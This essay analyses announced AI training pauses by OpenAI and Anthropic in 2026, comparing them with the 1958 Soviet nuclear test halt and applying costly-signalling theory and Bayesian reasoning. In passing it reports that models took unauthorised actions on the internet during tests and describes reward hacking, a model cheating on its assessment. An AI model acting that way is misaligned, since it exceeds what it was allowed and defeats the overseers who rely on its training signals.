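# Announced AI pauses: propaganda or credible restraint?

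## What an announced pause is and what it means to believe one

An announced pause is a public statement that the speaker has stopped, or will stop, a named activity for a time, regardless of what others do at first. States have made such statements about weapons. In March 1958, for example, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear bombs and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. In the second half of 2026, two rival American companies made similar statements about artificial intelligence: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

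The most recent announced pause came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The company wanted the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, which is how far a model behaves as its makers intend.

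A rival company that hears this has to decide whether to use the six weeks to get ahead, slow down too, or carry on as before. A government has to decide whether it still needs a law to slow companies down if they do so voluntarily, and a foreign government may wonder whether the announcement is true. A newspaper reader only forms an opinion of the company, often influenced by how the press covers the news. When OpenAI announced a pause in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough for it to continue, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented the news as a contest of nerve.

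### Five things people call a pause

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level yet built. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building one, the model learns from huge amounts of data. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, it learns by trial and error to earn a reward. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a known weakness of reinforcement learning, which is that a model may earn the reward in a way its trainers never intended, such as by cheating on the assessment. Anthropic and OpenAI both partly blamed their reinforcement learning set-ups for incidents in the summer of 2026, when their models took unauthorised actions on the internet during tests.

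"We have stopped training" can mean different things. Halting reinforcement learning delays models that are already well on the way to release, while postponing pretraining delays only the generation after them.

The simplest kind of pause is to stop work that is under way. In the summer, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

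Delaying work that has not begun is harder to judge, because an outsider has to know when the work would otherwise have started. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold in this sense in August, and Anthropic announced the same kind of delay in November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the key passage of the announcement on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. One commenter asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one batch of models and be moving its computers to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

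A company can also finish a model and not release it. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had no current plans to offer an unreleased model, "Model 2", outside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's own staff were using it heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work (tasks a model carries out over many steps by itself). Withholding a model from the public need not slow development, and may speed it up if the model is good at programming.

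A promise to stop if some condition is met does not halt any work when it is made. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, used to commit it to halting further scaling or deployment if its systems approached certain thresholds before adequate safeguards were ready. Anthropic later dropped that commitment, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the November delay, still contains a looser version. Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

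A call for a slowdown is a statement that everyone should go slower, and it need not commit the speaker to anything. In a June 2026 report, Anthropic urged the major laboratories to slow or temporarily pause frontier research. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days before its call. Over the summer, more than 1,100 employees of the leading companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if needed.

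Of these five, only stopping and delaying are announced pauses without qualification. Withholding a model is a pause in releases and should not be counted as a pause in research. When a company obeys a government order to suspend a model, observers learn little about what it would have chosen itself. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* recounts how the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026.

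The companies' own terms do not settle what counts as a pause. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in the same essay that announces a delay, and the LessWrong headline called that delay a pause. By September the companies had settled on "pacing" for a mixture of staged releases, slower releases and halted training runs. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) commented, "But neither is stopping." Someone who says that Anthropic has paused and someone who says that it has not may both be describing the same six weeks accurately.

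### Propaganda and restraint

Washington first called the Soviet announcement of 1958 propaganda. Propaganda is communication meant to move opinion in the speaker's favour, whether or not it is true.

Restraint means not doing something that one could do and has some reason to do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, to mean a US decision not to threaten its adversaries' survival even if powerful AI would let it do so. In the paper's account of credibility, which applies more widely, a commitment is a pledge to do or not do something in the future, and it is credible when the other side believes the speaker will keep it. Credible restraint, then, is restraint that others have good reason to believe in.

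A pause can be both propaganda and credible restraint, though many arguments about pauses assume that showing one disproves the other. The American side of the 1958 story is an example. The White House had considered declaring a halt to American tests to get ahead of Moscow. *Nuclear Test Ban* (1958), in the New Zealand daily the *Press*, reported that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles disclosed the meeting where this was discussed and explained that the United States could not adopt such a plan merely for propaganda purposes. But if President Eisenhower had declared the halt only for propaganda, the American tests would still have stopped.

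Private papers also show mixed motives. On 7 April 1958, according to an editorial note in the U.S. State Department's documentary history, Eisenhower liked a suggestion for a high-level conference on ending both tests and the production of nuclear weapons, partly because it might "make Khrushchev squirm". In a later message, printed in the same history as *Telegram 8816 to London*, he proposed making an offer to the Soviet leader privately and publishing it only after he had had time to answer, so that it would not look like a "propagandistic gesture". Publicity changes how an offer looks, but it doesn't settle whether the speaker would carry it out, so an observer who has proved that a pause was staged for an audience still has to find out whether anything stopped.

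### What there is to believe

An observer who says "I believe them" about a pause may hold any of five beliefs:

- the halt is happening;
- it costs the speaker something;
- it will last;
- the motive is the stated one;
- it calls for a response.

People often accept some of these and reject others. *World Reactions To Soviet A-Bomb Move*, a dispatch from London on 1 April 1958, reported several combinations within a day of the Soviet announcement. The French newspaper *Le Figaro* complained that Moscow had given no indication of any means of control, and so doubted whether anyone could know that the tests had stopped. The American government warned that the promise could be broken secretly at any time. The *Daily Sketch* in London called the announcement a trick, while other British papers took the decision at face value and wanted Britain to make a similar gesture. Many of them also regretted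 that the Soviet Union had won a propaganda victory and that Britain had not moved earlier, which makes sense only if something can be both successful propaganda and a good thing to do.

In the official American reply, *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, Eisenhower (1958) raised both what the Soviet Union was giving up by pausing its tests and how long the pause would last. He found it peculiar that the Soviet Union should renounce tests just after finishing a series "of unprecedented intensity", and add in small type that it might resume if the United States went ahead with its own.

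The comments on Anthropic's delay divide along similar lines. The LessWrong commenter who suspected that the delay fell in a natural gap between training runs doubted that Anthropic was giving much up. Another thought the company was making sacrifices beyond the delay, such as moving a significant number of researchers from building capabilities to safety work. A third noticed that the six weeks would end around the time the new US Congress took its seats, and became more suspicious of the motive. A fourth thought someone inside the company would blow the whistle on a fake pause announced so publicly, which is a reason to believe the halt is happening.

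Readers can doubt a company's motive for pausing and still believe that it will pause. In September, after Amodei had called for a slower pace across the industry, 张 wrote in *三巨头支持“放缓”、OpenAI推迟IPO*, for a Chinese financial news site, that investors would accept slowing down for safety far more readily than an admission that a company could not afford to keep spending. 张 read the call as a way of managing expectations before the companies sold shares to the public, but granted that safety and commercial motives can coexist. A company that slows down to save money has still slowed down, though one might reasonably expect it to speed up again when funding is easier to get.

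Whether a pause calls for a response is the belief that depends least on the others. A rival can be sure that a halt is real, expensive and sincere and conclude that now is the time to pull ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) works this out in a mathematical model of competing laboratories. One laboratory commits itself to a slower pace and the rest choose whatever pace then suits them best. Starting from a position where all the laboratories are much alike, a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down if

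Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if the ratio is smaller. Here Π/B is the size of the prize for winning relative to the stake, and N is the number of laboratories. The paper's standard case has three laboratories and a ratio of 3, which sits exactly on the boundary, so a small slowdown by one changes nothing in the others, although a larger one does make them slow. The formula also puts the boundary at 8 for four laboratories and at 15 for five. In this model, in other words, the more competitors there are, the larger the prize has to be before a little restraint by one of them draws restraint from the others.

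An observer usually starts with only the statement. Cheap talk is a statement that is as easy to make insincerely as sincerely, so it proves little. A costly signal is an act that an insincere party would lose too much by imitating, so it is evidence of sincerity. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* starts from the problem that listeners discount words when they know the speaker has reason to mislead. A brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also counts statements as costly signals if the sender would later suffer political, reputational or financial losses for backing down.

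AI raises a further difficulty, which *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls "fakeability", meaning how hard it is to send the signal without performing the act. A chief executive can publish the same essay whether or not the company has paused.

### Why 1958, and where the comparison fails

Weapons programmes run tests because calculation leaves their designers unsure. *Reasons for Nuclear Testing* (Fetter, 1992) lists the purposes people have proposed, including trying out new designs, checking that stockpiled weapons still work, making them safer, keeping weapon scientists in practice, and finding out what an explosion does to military equipment. NTI (2023), a non-profit working on nuclear risks, gives a list from a US Defense Department handbook that adds correcting faults in weapons already in service.

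Most American nuclear tests in the 1950s used experimental devices stripped down to answer particular design questions, not finished weapons, according to *Background Information on Nevada Nuclear Tests* (1957), the Nevada Test Organization's public booklet on the need for the tests and their value. A test halt therefore leaves a country its bombs, factories and laboratories, but takes away one way of learning how to make better bombs. Similarly, a company that pauses AI training keeps its existing models, and its staff keep working.

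In both cases, a competitor in a race also announced to the world, before any agreed inspection, that it would hold back, and its rivals had to answer in public. This similarity is probably enough for judging how people react to such an announcement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that the comparison can supply cautionary lessons and widen the range of policies people will consider, even if the two technologies are not closely alike. Applying nuclear policies directly to AI would require a much closer likeness.

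The first weak point is the number of parties. Khrushchev (1958), in *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai*, told the Chinese premier that agreement was relatively easy because only three countries had the bomb, and would become more complicated as others acquired it. AI is already in that more complicated position. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) adds that fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas AI models spread cheaply once their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are public. Companies also differ from states because they have shareholders and customers to keep, and a government that can overrule their choices.

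The other weak point in the comparison with nuclear testing is that AI training is harder to detect. *What If Anthropic Is Right* notes that test explosions have unmistakable signatures, whereas a frontier training run can take place in a commercial data centre that looks like thousands of others, on computers the company may only be renting. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* goes further, concluding that a pause is meaningless if nobody can detect cheating.

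The contrast is real, but it is sharper today than it was in 1958. The LessWrong post's claim is about the present, when even an underground test is nearly impossible to hide. In his April letter, Eisenhower worried about "the present possibility of conducting some types of tests under conditions of secrecy", and proposed that technicians from both sides immediately start working out what control would require. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) expects AI inspectors to face several of the same problems, such as protecting sensitive information and keeping count of equipment that also has civilian uses. It also judged that states would accept less expense and intrusion for AI than they had for nuclear weapons, because AI security was then a low priority for them, but that this might change as the risks became more pressing.

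## The Soviet test halt of 1958 and the American answer

Before 1958, both governments had offered to stop testing, each on terms the other would not accept. In his letter to Zhou, Khrushchev listed Soviet proposals from the previous three years, including one for a trial halt of two or three years under international supervision. Eisenhower (1957), in *Statement by the President After Authorizing Inclusion of Nuclear Test Suspension*, agreed on 21 August 1957 to stop for up to two years, but only as part of a wider disarmament agreement. Washington wanted that agreement to include a supervised end to the production of new material for bombs, which officials called the "cut-off", but Moscow refused the supervision.

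By the following winter, American officials knew this position was unpopular. On 14 February, one of them warned Eisenhower in *Memorandum to the President* (1958) that much of the world saw an end to testing as "long overdue" and as something public opinion was forcing on a reluctant United States. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was running its largest test series so far, which ended in March.

### The halt that Washington considered first

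On 24 March, a week before the Soviet announcement, Dulles told Eisenhower that Khrushchev might announce a voluntary suspension within two or three days, and proposed that Eisenhower make an announcement first. Dulles's *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* describes a plan for the President to say, as that year's Pacific tests opened, that the United States did not intend to test again for two years after them.

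Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which developed and tested the bombs, strongly opposed the proposal. So did Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, and General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Eisenhower asked whether they could make it a more or less routine administrative announcement, but that raised difficulties too, and they let the proposal drop. Dulles was particularly impressed by Twining's remark that the allies might think the United States had become frightened. He also worried that an announcement without preparation would embarrass the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer.

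*Memorandum for the Record by Goodpaster*, written by Eisenhower's staff secretary, records that Strauss telephoned the White House the next day to say that Dulles now agreed with him. At about the same time, Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, called Dulles. Lodge expected the Russians to announce a halt first, and thought Washington should consider announcing that it would stop testing after its next series. In *Record of Telephone Conversation Between Lodge and John Foster Dulles*, published in the State Department's Foreign Relations of the United States, Dulles replies that they had worked on the idea all weekend and decided against it. He added that each decision like this might be right, but that in the long run they made the country look militaristic.

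On 1 April Dulles said publicly that the country could not adopt the plan merely for propaganda. He did not mention the objection that had struck him most in private, which was about looking frightened. Although Dulles had proposed a unilateral ban, Senator Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who chaired the Senate's disarmament subcommittee, then asserted that Dulles had advised Eisenhower to reject one, the Press reported.

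### The announcement and the two letters

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, announced the halt on 31 March to a joint session of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament. Its members cheered him repeatedly, according to *USSR Ends H-Tests*, a Canadian newspaper report. The US government had expected the news for days and replied within an hour.

The Soviet decree contained an escape clause. If the other nuclear powers went on testing, the Soviet government would be free to decide about its own tests in light of its security, according to Khrushchev's later summary in *Letter dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative* (Arkadev, 1958), a Soviet document circulated at the United Nations. Khrushchev put it more bluntly in his letter to Eisenhower of 4 April. In the version released by the Soviet news agency Tass and reported in *End of Nuclear Tests* (N.Z. Press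 Association, 1958), he wrote that if the others continued, the Soviet Union would have "no other choice" but to consider itself free of the commitment. The United States had announced its Pacific test series months earlier, so Khrushchev knew when he signed that American tests would almost certainly release him from his promise within weeks.

Eisenhower's reply of 8 April complained about the timing and argued that the weapons were the real problem and the tests a lesser one. He also recalled that Moscow had never answered an Anglo-American offer of March 1957 to register tests in advance and allow limited international observation of them. His invitation to both sides' technicians to start studying controls had the largest consequences. American policy had until then tied a test halt to the cut-off, and that morning he and Dulles discussed by telephone whether the invitation meant studying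 how to inspect a test halt without also studying how to inspect the cut-off. Eisenhower thought the question was "not an easy one", but they agreed that supervision in any field would be a step forward, according to the *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States.

The following day a reporter asked Eisenhower whether he would consider suspending tests after the coming series. In *The President's News Conference* (Eisenhower, 1958), he answered that he would consider it "very seriously" if his scientists had largely found out what they needed to know. He said he would do it as a unilateral statement, because he had no certain way of checking what anyone else was doing.

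### From the Pacific tests to the moratorium

The American series, Operation Hardtack, began on 28 April and produced thirty-five explosions in the Pacific by August. The United States had invited foreign scientists to watch one of them. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Soviet Union declined on 8 May and accused Washington of trying to make the United Nations an accomplice in the tests.

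Over the summer Eisenhower came to expect that he would have to stop testing, and he wanted to finish the necessary tests first. On 10 July he was inclined to tell the AEC to add to Hardtack any further tests that it and the Defense Department really needed, according to *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (Greene, 1958). Nineteen more explosions followed in Nevada, the last on 30 October.

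The study that Eisenhower had suggested in April took place at Geneva from the start of July until 21 August. Experts from eight countries agreed that a control system could detect violations of a test ban. The next day, in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts Proposing Negotiations* (Eisenhower, 1958), Eisenhower proposed talks on a permanent system, to open by 31 October. If the other nuclear powers accepted, the United States would stop testing for one year from the start of the talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. It would then renew the halt a year at a time if an agreed inspection system was working and wider arms control was making satisfactory progress. Britain made a similar statement the same day.

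Khrushchev accepted the date but attacked the terms. In his answers to *Pravda*, which Arkadev forwarded, he called a one-year suspension meaningless and the conditions far-fetched. He also said that the Western tests since March had released the Soviet Union from its own promise. The Soviet Union resumed testing in the Arctic in late September, six months after announcing its halt. In a statement at the end of October (Sobolev, 1958, *Letter dated 31 October 1958 from the Permanent Representative*), the Soviet government claimed the right to match every American and British explosion since 31 March, one for one.

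On 31 October the talks opened and the United States and Britain stopped testing. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs, on 1 and 3 November. On 7 November, in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (Eisenhower, 1958), Eisenhower said that these tests relieved the United States of any obligation under its offer. He said it would still keep to the suspension "for the time being" and that he hoped the Soviet Union would do the same.

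The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain went almost three years without testing, without a signed agreement. In August 1959 Eisenhower extended the American halt by two months, overruling the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, as Time reported. The Soviet government promised that month not to resume testing unless the Western powers did, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atom Tests*. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower then let the American pledge lapse on 31 December 1959, promising only to give notice before any new test.

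The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961 and had announced its decision only at the end of August. The United States resumed testing underground two weeks later. Neither the United States nor Britain had tested during the moratorium, although France, which had not promised to stop testing, had exploded four bombs in the Sahara since February 1960.

### What made the halt easy to discount

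The American objections concerned the timing, the release clause and the lack of inspection.

- The halt followed a completed series. A country that has just finished testing has results to analyse and new devices to prepare, so it can stay quiet for some months without giving much up. Khrushchev made the same argument against Eisenhower's August offer, saying that a year was exactly the time needed to prepare the next series. His own halt lasted half as long. The Soviet statement in Sobolev went on to accuse the West of proposing to stop after a hasty series, "the most intense yet held", which is nearly what Eisenhower had written about the Soviet tests in April.

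- The promise depended on what others did. Eisenhower's remark about "small type" was a little unfair, since Tass published the clause and Federation of American Scientists' *Cessation of Nuclear Tests?* (1958), a newsletter dated the day of the announcement, reported it straight away. The trouble was that the Soviet Union could claim its freedom as soon as the Americans began a series that was already on the calendar. Nobody reading the clause in April could tell whether Moscow meant to stop testing or to rest until the autumn.

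- Nobody could inspect. Khrushchev's letter spoke of establishing "the necessary international control", but he offered no inspection of the halt he had just declared. Washington could fairly answer that the Soviet Union might break its word in secret.

Dulles evidently thought such a gesture had some value when it came from his own side, since the statement he had drafted for Eisenhower a week earlier had all three weaknesses. The halt would have taken effect after a large American test series, and the United States could have resumed testing if that was in the interest of the free world. The statement offered no inspection of the halt, only the hope that announcing it would improve the chances of a safeguarded agreement.

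### What made it hard to dismiss

Other features of the halt counted in its favour with people who had no particular trust in Khrushchev.

- Anyone could understand it. The Soviet Union had been testing bombs and now said it would stop. The American position ran through inspection, production and stockpiles, and was much harder to put in a headline. At a briefing before Eisenhower's press conference of 2 April, described in *Pre-press Conference*, his staff had a list of seventeen proposals the United States had made to the Soviets. The note of the meeting asks whether there was any way to get them into the newspapers, and complains that any Soviet proposal was big news.

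- Other countries would probably notice a breach. Five days before the announcement, in *The President's News Conference* (Eisenhower, 1958), Eisenhower himself said that with proper inspection all but very small tests ought to be detectable. Even without inspectors, the AEC was able to announce the Soviet explosions of early November within days. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA and the secretary of state's brother, expected the Soviets not to cheat on an agreement if they ran a substantial risk of being caught. He thought they would either conform or find an excuse to denounce it.

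- People were already afraid of fallout, the radioactive dust that explosions spread. Khrushchev's letters cited an appeal by 9,235 scholars from 44 countries, sent to the United Nations in January. On the American side, the AEC's own advisory committee wrote on 7 May that the country was approaching a crisis over continued testing. It thought much of the public's unease rested on exaggerated arguments, but still recommended that the President promise to reduce fallout sharply, according to the notes to Dulles's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Dulles* and Strauss. That spring four protesters tried to sail a thirty-foot ketch, the *Golden Rule*, into the American test area.

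- The United States was about to test. Governments can often let a rival's proposal die by saying little about it. In 1958 the Americans exploded their first Pacific bomb four weeks after the Soviet announcement and went on for six months, so everyone could see that they had refused. By the end of October the Soviet government was counting some fifty American explosions since its halt, which roughly matches the American total.

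### How American newspapers judged Washington

American papers could criticise their own government without believing the Soviet Union. *Press Views On A-Test Ban*, a dispatch from New York on 2 April held in Papers Past, quoted the Cleveland *Plain Dealer*'s response to the official complaint that the Soviet announcement was propaganda. The newspaper agreed that it was, but called it propaganda "of the most effective sort" and said that millions of people who feared the tests would applaud the announcement.

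The *Providence Journal* called the announcement "a smashing propaganda victory" and blamed much of the damage on Washington's "timid and awkward" handling. It found it especially embarrassing that the government had publicly predicted the Soviet move but, when it came, could only repeat stale complaints that it was insincere. Some Democrats in Congress also accused the administration of timidity, according to *World Reactions To Soviet A-Bomb Move*.

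News agencies chose these few reactions in the first two days, so the selection may not represent what most American papers thought. The *New York Times*, in the same dispatch, was more concerned with the terms of a summit meeting and expected only more propaganda from Moscow. But the two critical editorials show why calling the halt insincere worked so badly as a reply. Both papers more or less agreed with the charge, but it did not answer their complaint that the United States had no gesture of its own.

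### Why sceptical officials changed the policy

On 26 April, Dulles privately told four outside advisers on disarmament that the United States might lose Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom over the next few years unless it did something within months to show that it favoured reducing arms. The record of the meeting is enclosed in *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (Dulles, 1958). In a memorandum to Eisenhower four days later, he judged that the political losses from more testing would outweigh the "slight military gains", and recommended a conditional halt after Hardtack (State Department, 1958).

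By early August he was putting it more strongly. He said that the Japanese government could not stand with the United States and that India would not, according to the *Memorandum of Conversation* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. He thought that as long as the United States could still retaliate, it was in greater danger of being "isolated, encircled and strangled" than of suffering a massive atomic attack.

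Others doubted that stopping tests would win much goodwill. Strauss pointed out in April that the gains from "Atoms for Peace", Eisenhower's popular 1953 proposal for peaceful nuclear cooperation, had soon faded. Quarles was sceptical too. Robert Lovett, one of the four advisers, feared that an argument over how much inspection was enough would make the Americans look obstructive.

Yet Lovett came to support an announcement if it made a summit meeting less likely, although he was sure the Soviets would never accept adequate inspection. General Walter Bedell Smith, another of the four, said they should not delude themselves about inspection, but he favoured the announcement anyway.

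An American halt could make sense even if the Soviet one was insincere, because its purpose was not to reward Soviet sincerity. The pressure on Dulles came from voters in Britain, Germany and Japan, and he would not have changed their minds by satisfying himself that Khrushchev was cynical. The advisers' plan also required very little trust. The United States would stop testing for a limited time and resume if no inspection system was in place by the end of it. If the Soviets refused inspectors, they would have to do so in public. Dulles told Eisenhower this would "put the ball back in the Soviet court".

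Some officials also thought a halt would benefit the United States even if Khrushchev had announced the Soviet one purely for effect. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, argued that the country would lead in warheads once the Hardtack tests were over, and that further testing would help the Soviet programme more than the American one.

The officials did take care not to appear to be following Moscow's lead. John McCloy, also on the advisory panel, preferred a unilateral American announcement to merely accepting a Soviet proposal. In August, Philip Farley of the State Department warned that any delay after the Geneva conference would give the Soviets time for a propaganda barrage, and that a later change in American policy would then seem to be the result.

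American officials also expected others to judge them as they had judged Khrushchev. At a White House meeting, which Goodpaster wrote up on 25 August in *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, Acting Secretary of State Christian Herter raised the possibility of a nine-month halt. He said its disadvantage was that the United States would seem to be stopping only until it was ready for another test series in mid-1959. Eisenhower offered a one-year halt, but Khrushchev still accused the United States of stopping only until it was ready to test again.

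### How much of the change was due to the halt

American policy was moving toward a test halt before Gromyko spoke. Eisenhower had accepted a two-year suspension in principle in 1957, though only as part of the larger package. On 27 March 1958, a panel of scientists and officials under the physicist Hans Bethe submitted its report on whether a halt could be monitored, according to *Arms Control and Disarmament* in Foreign Relations of the United States. Dulles had proposed his pre-emptive halt three days earlier, but he did so because he expected a Soviet one, so the prospect of Khrushchev's gesture was already influencing Washington.

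The scientific advice was probably necessary for the change. In April the President's Science Advisory Committee concluded that an inspected halt after Hardtack would serve American military interests, and questioned whether marginal improvements justified five more years of testing. This gave Eisenhower an expert answer to the Defense Department and the AEC, which still wanted to test. Without it he would have had to overrule them on political grounds alone.

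The United States faced allied pressure both to stop testing and to delay a halt. Dulles said that the Japanese, British and German governments understood the American position but were themselves precarious, so the push to stop came mainly from their publics. The British government wanted to complete its own tests, and would not give up later ones unless the Americans shared their results. Congress changed the law in July to allow such sharing. Even so, Macmillan urged Eisenhower to postpone the August statement, in one of the messages listed in Foreign Relations of the United States. Eisenhower wrote back about the political necessity of the announcement.

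Few people in Washington had planned for the Geneva conference to commit them to a test halt. But in early August Quarles, who had opposed a halt in March and April, told his colleagues that by entering the talks they had implicitly committed themselves to stopping if the two sides could agree on inspection. He did not see how they could now back out. John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss at the AEC, disagreed that they had made any such commitment. If Quarles was right, the pressure the talks put on Washington came partly from the Soviet halt, though it looks like a separate cause, because Eisenhower had proposed the technical study in his answer to Khrushchev.

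The Soviet halt probably explains when and how the Americans stopped better than it explains why they were willing to stop. Eisenhower's scientists favoured a halt and foreign opinion was hostile to testing, so he might well have suspended it at some point after Hardtack. It is harder to see why, without the Soviet example, he would have done so before any inspection system existed. His scientists had recommended an inspected halt, and his briefing on 2 April still made a halt conditional on ending the production of weapons material and beginning inspection. By November, as Time (1958) pointed out, the United States had stopped mainly on good faith, which the administration had said only a year earlier it would never do.

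## Why cost makes restraint believable

When the Soviet Union announced its test halt, American officials had little to judge it by except the wording and what they already thought of Khrushchev. Signalling theory, which economists and political scientists both use, deals with situations like this. It distinguishes cheap talk from costly signals by what the act or statement would have cost someone who didn't mean it.

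Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, made an early version of the argument in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). The profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* describes his distinction between signals, which a government can send "on the cheap", and indices. Indices are better evidence of how a government will behave because they cost too much, or are too closely tied to its character, to fake easily. Gromyko's speech to the Supreme Soviet was a signal, whereas an abandoned test site would have been an index.

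Jervis also noted that if governments discount cheap signals, one would expect them to send few, yet much of international relations consists of little else. He thought President Kennedy's measures in the 1961 Berlin crisis, for example, were cheap and hardly improved the American military position.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) later distinguished two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the start, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by committing so publicly that their own voters will punish them if they back out.

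### Four kinds of cost

The political scientist Kai Quek noticed that Fearon's two methods differ both in when the speaker bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on keeping the promise. The other two combinations give two more kinds of signal, which Quek added in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. In 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in their brief for CSET, the source of the AI examples here.

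- **Sunk costs.** The speaker pays at the start and cannot get the money back, whether or not it keeps its word. A company that builds large facilities for testing AI models has paid a cost of this kind.

- **Tied-hands costs.** The speaker pays later, and only if it breaks its promise. A public commitment to test its models costs an honest company nothing extra, but embarrasses a company that skips the tests.

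- **Installment costs.** The speaker pays later, over a period, and keeping the promise does not get the money back. An example is keeping account of how the AI chips in a data centre are used, year after year.

- **Reducible costs.** The speaker pays at the start but can earn the money back by doing what it promised. CSET gives the example of investing in models whose workings people can interpret. A deposit that a company recovers only if it completes its pause would be a purer case.

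Real acts usually combine these kinds of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* describes an AI case from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic published a 244-page safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because it was so good at cyberattacks. The work on the report was a sunk cost, and the lost sales were an installment cost that grew for as long as Anthropic held the model back, though it gave selected partners access.

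The cost of an announced pause comes mostly in installments, as the pause goes on. When Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, the company had not yet lost any time. Quek points out that listeners have to believe the speaker will keep bearing the cost, so a speaker who can skip later installments may need something else to bind it. The public promise partly binds Anthropic, which would look bad if it started training early and somebody found out.

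Quek also tested how people respond to each kind of cost. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about an imaginary country that threatened war over a piece of territory. The threat had cost it nothing, a little or a lot, and participants rated how likely the country was to carry it out. With sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, only a large cost made the threat more believable than one that cost nothing. Reducible costs helped even when small. The experiment was about threats, and people may judge promises of restraint differently. But if the pattern carries over, a company that gives up a little may get no more credit than one that gives up nothing.

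### The separation condition

For a pause to tell observers anything, sincere parties have to be more likely to announce one than opportunists, who want only the advantage of being believed. The clearest case is one in which every sincere party pauses and no opportunist does. That happens when

sincere party's net cost < gain from being believed < opportunist's net cost

The net cost of a pause is what the party loses by pausing minus what it gains, which might be lighter regulation, easier recruitment or a rival that slows down too.

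Suppose, to use invented figures, that a pause would cost any company $400 million in delayed sales. A sincere company values the safety work it can do in that time at $250 million, so its net cost is $150 million. An opportunist places no value on the safety work and would have used the time to gain a lead worth another $200 million, so its net cost is $600 million. If being believed is worth $300 million, the sincere company pauses and the opportunist does not. If it is worth $700 million, both pause, and observers cannot use the announcement to distinguish them. If it is worth only $100 million, neither pauses.

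*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) explains that a credible signal has to be costly for a dishonest sender but doesn't have to be for an honest one. A company that really wants six weeks for safety work will mind the delay less than its rivals would, and its pause can still be credible. A common complaint about pauses is that the company wanted the time anyway and so gave nothing up. This complaint succeeds only if an opportunist would also have given up little, for example because the pause fell between two training runs.

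The formula assumes that sincere and opportunistic companies gain equally from being believed, but opportunists probably gain more. Yoder notes that states with hostile aims often have strong reasons to seem friendly, because trust lets them grow stronger before anyone resists. If the same is true of companies, a pause has to cost opportunists correspondingly more to deter them from using it to win trust.

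### How far one announcement should move an observer

In practice some sincere parties stay silent and some opportunists pay. Bayes' rule shows how much an observer should then learn from an announcement:

P(sincere, given the announcement) = p × s / [p × s + (1 − p) × o]

Here p is the observer's prior probability that the party is sincere, s is the chance that a sincere party announces a pause, and o is the chance that an opportunist does. The figures below are illustrative and are not estimates for any real company or state.

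Suppose an observer thinks 30% of the parties that might announce a pause are sincere. Of 1,000 such parties, 300 would be sincere and 700 would be opportunists. Sincere parties announce a pause 80% of the time, which makes 240 announcements. If a pause requires little sacrifice, opportunists announce one 60% of the time, adding 420. Only 240 of the 660 announcements are sincere, so an announcement raises the observer's belief that a party is sincere from 30% to about 36%.

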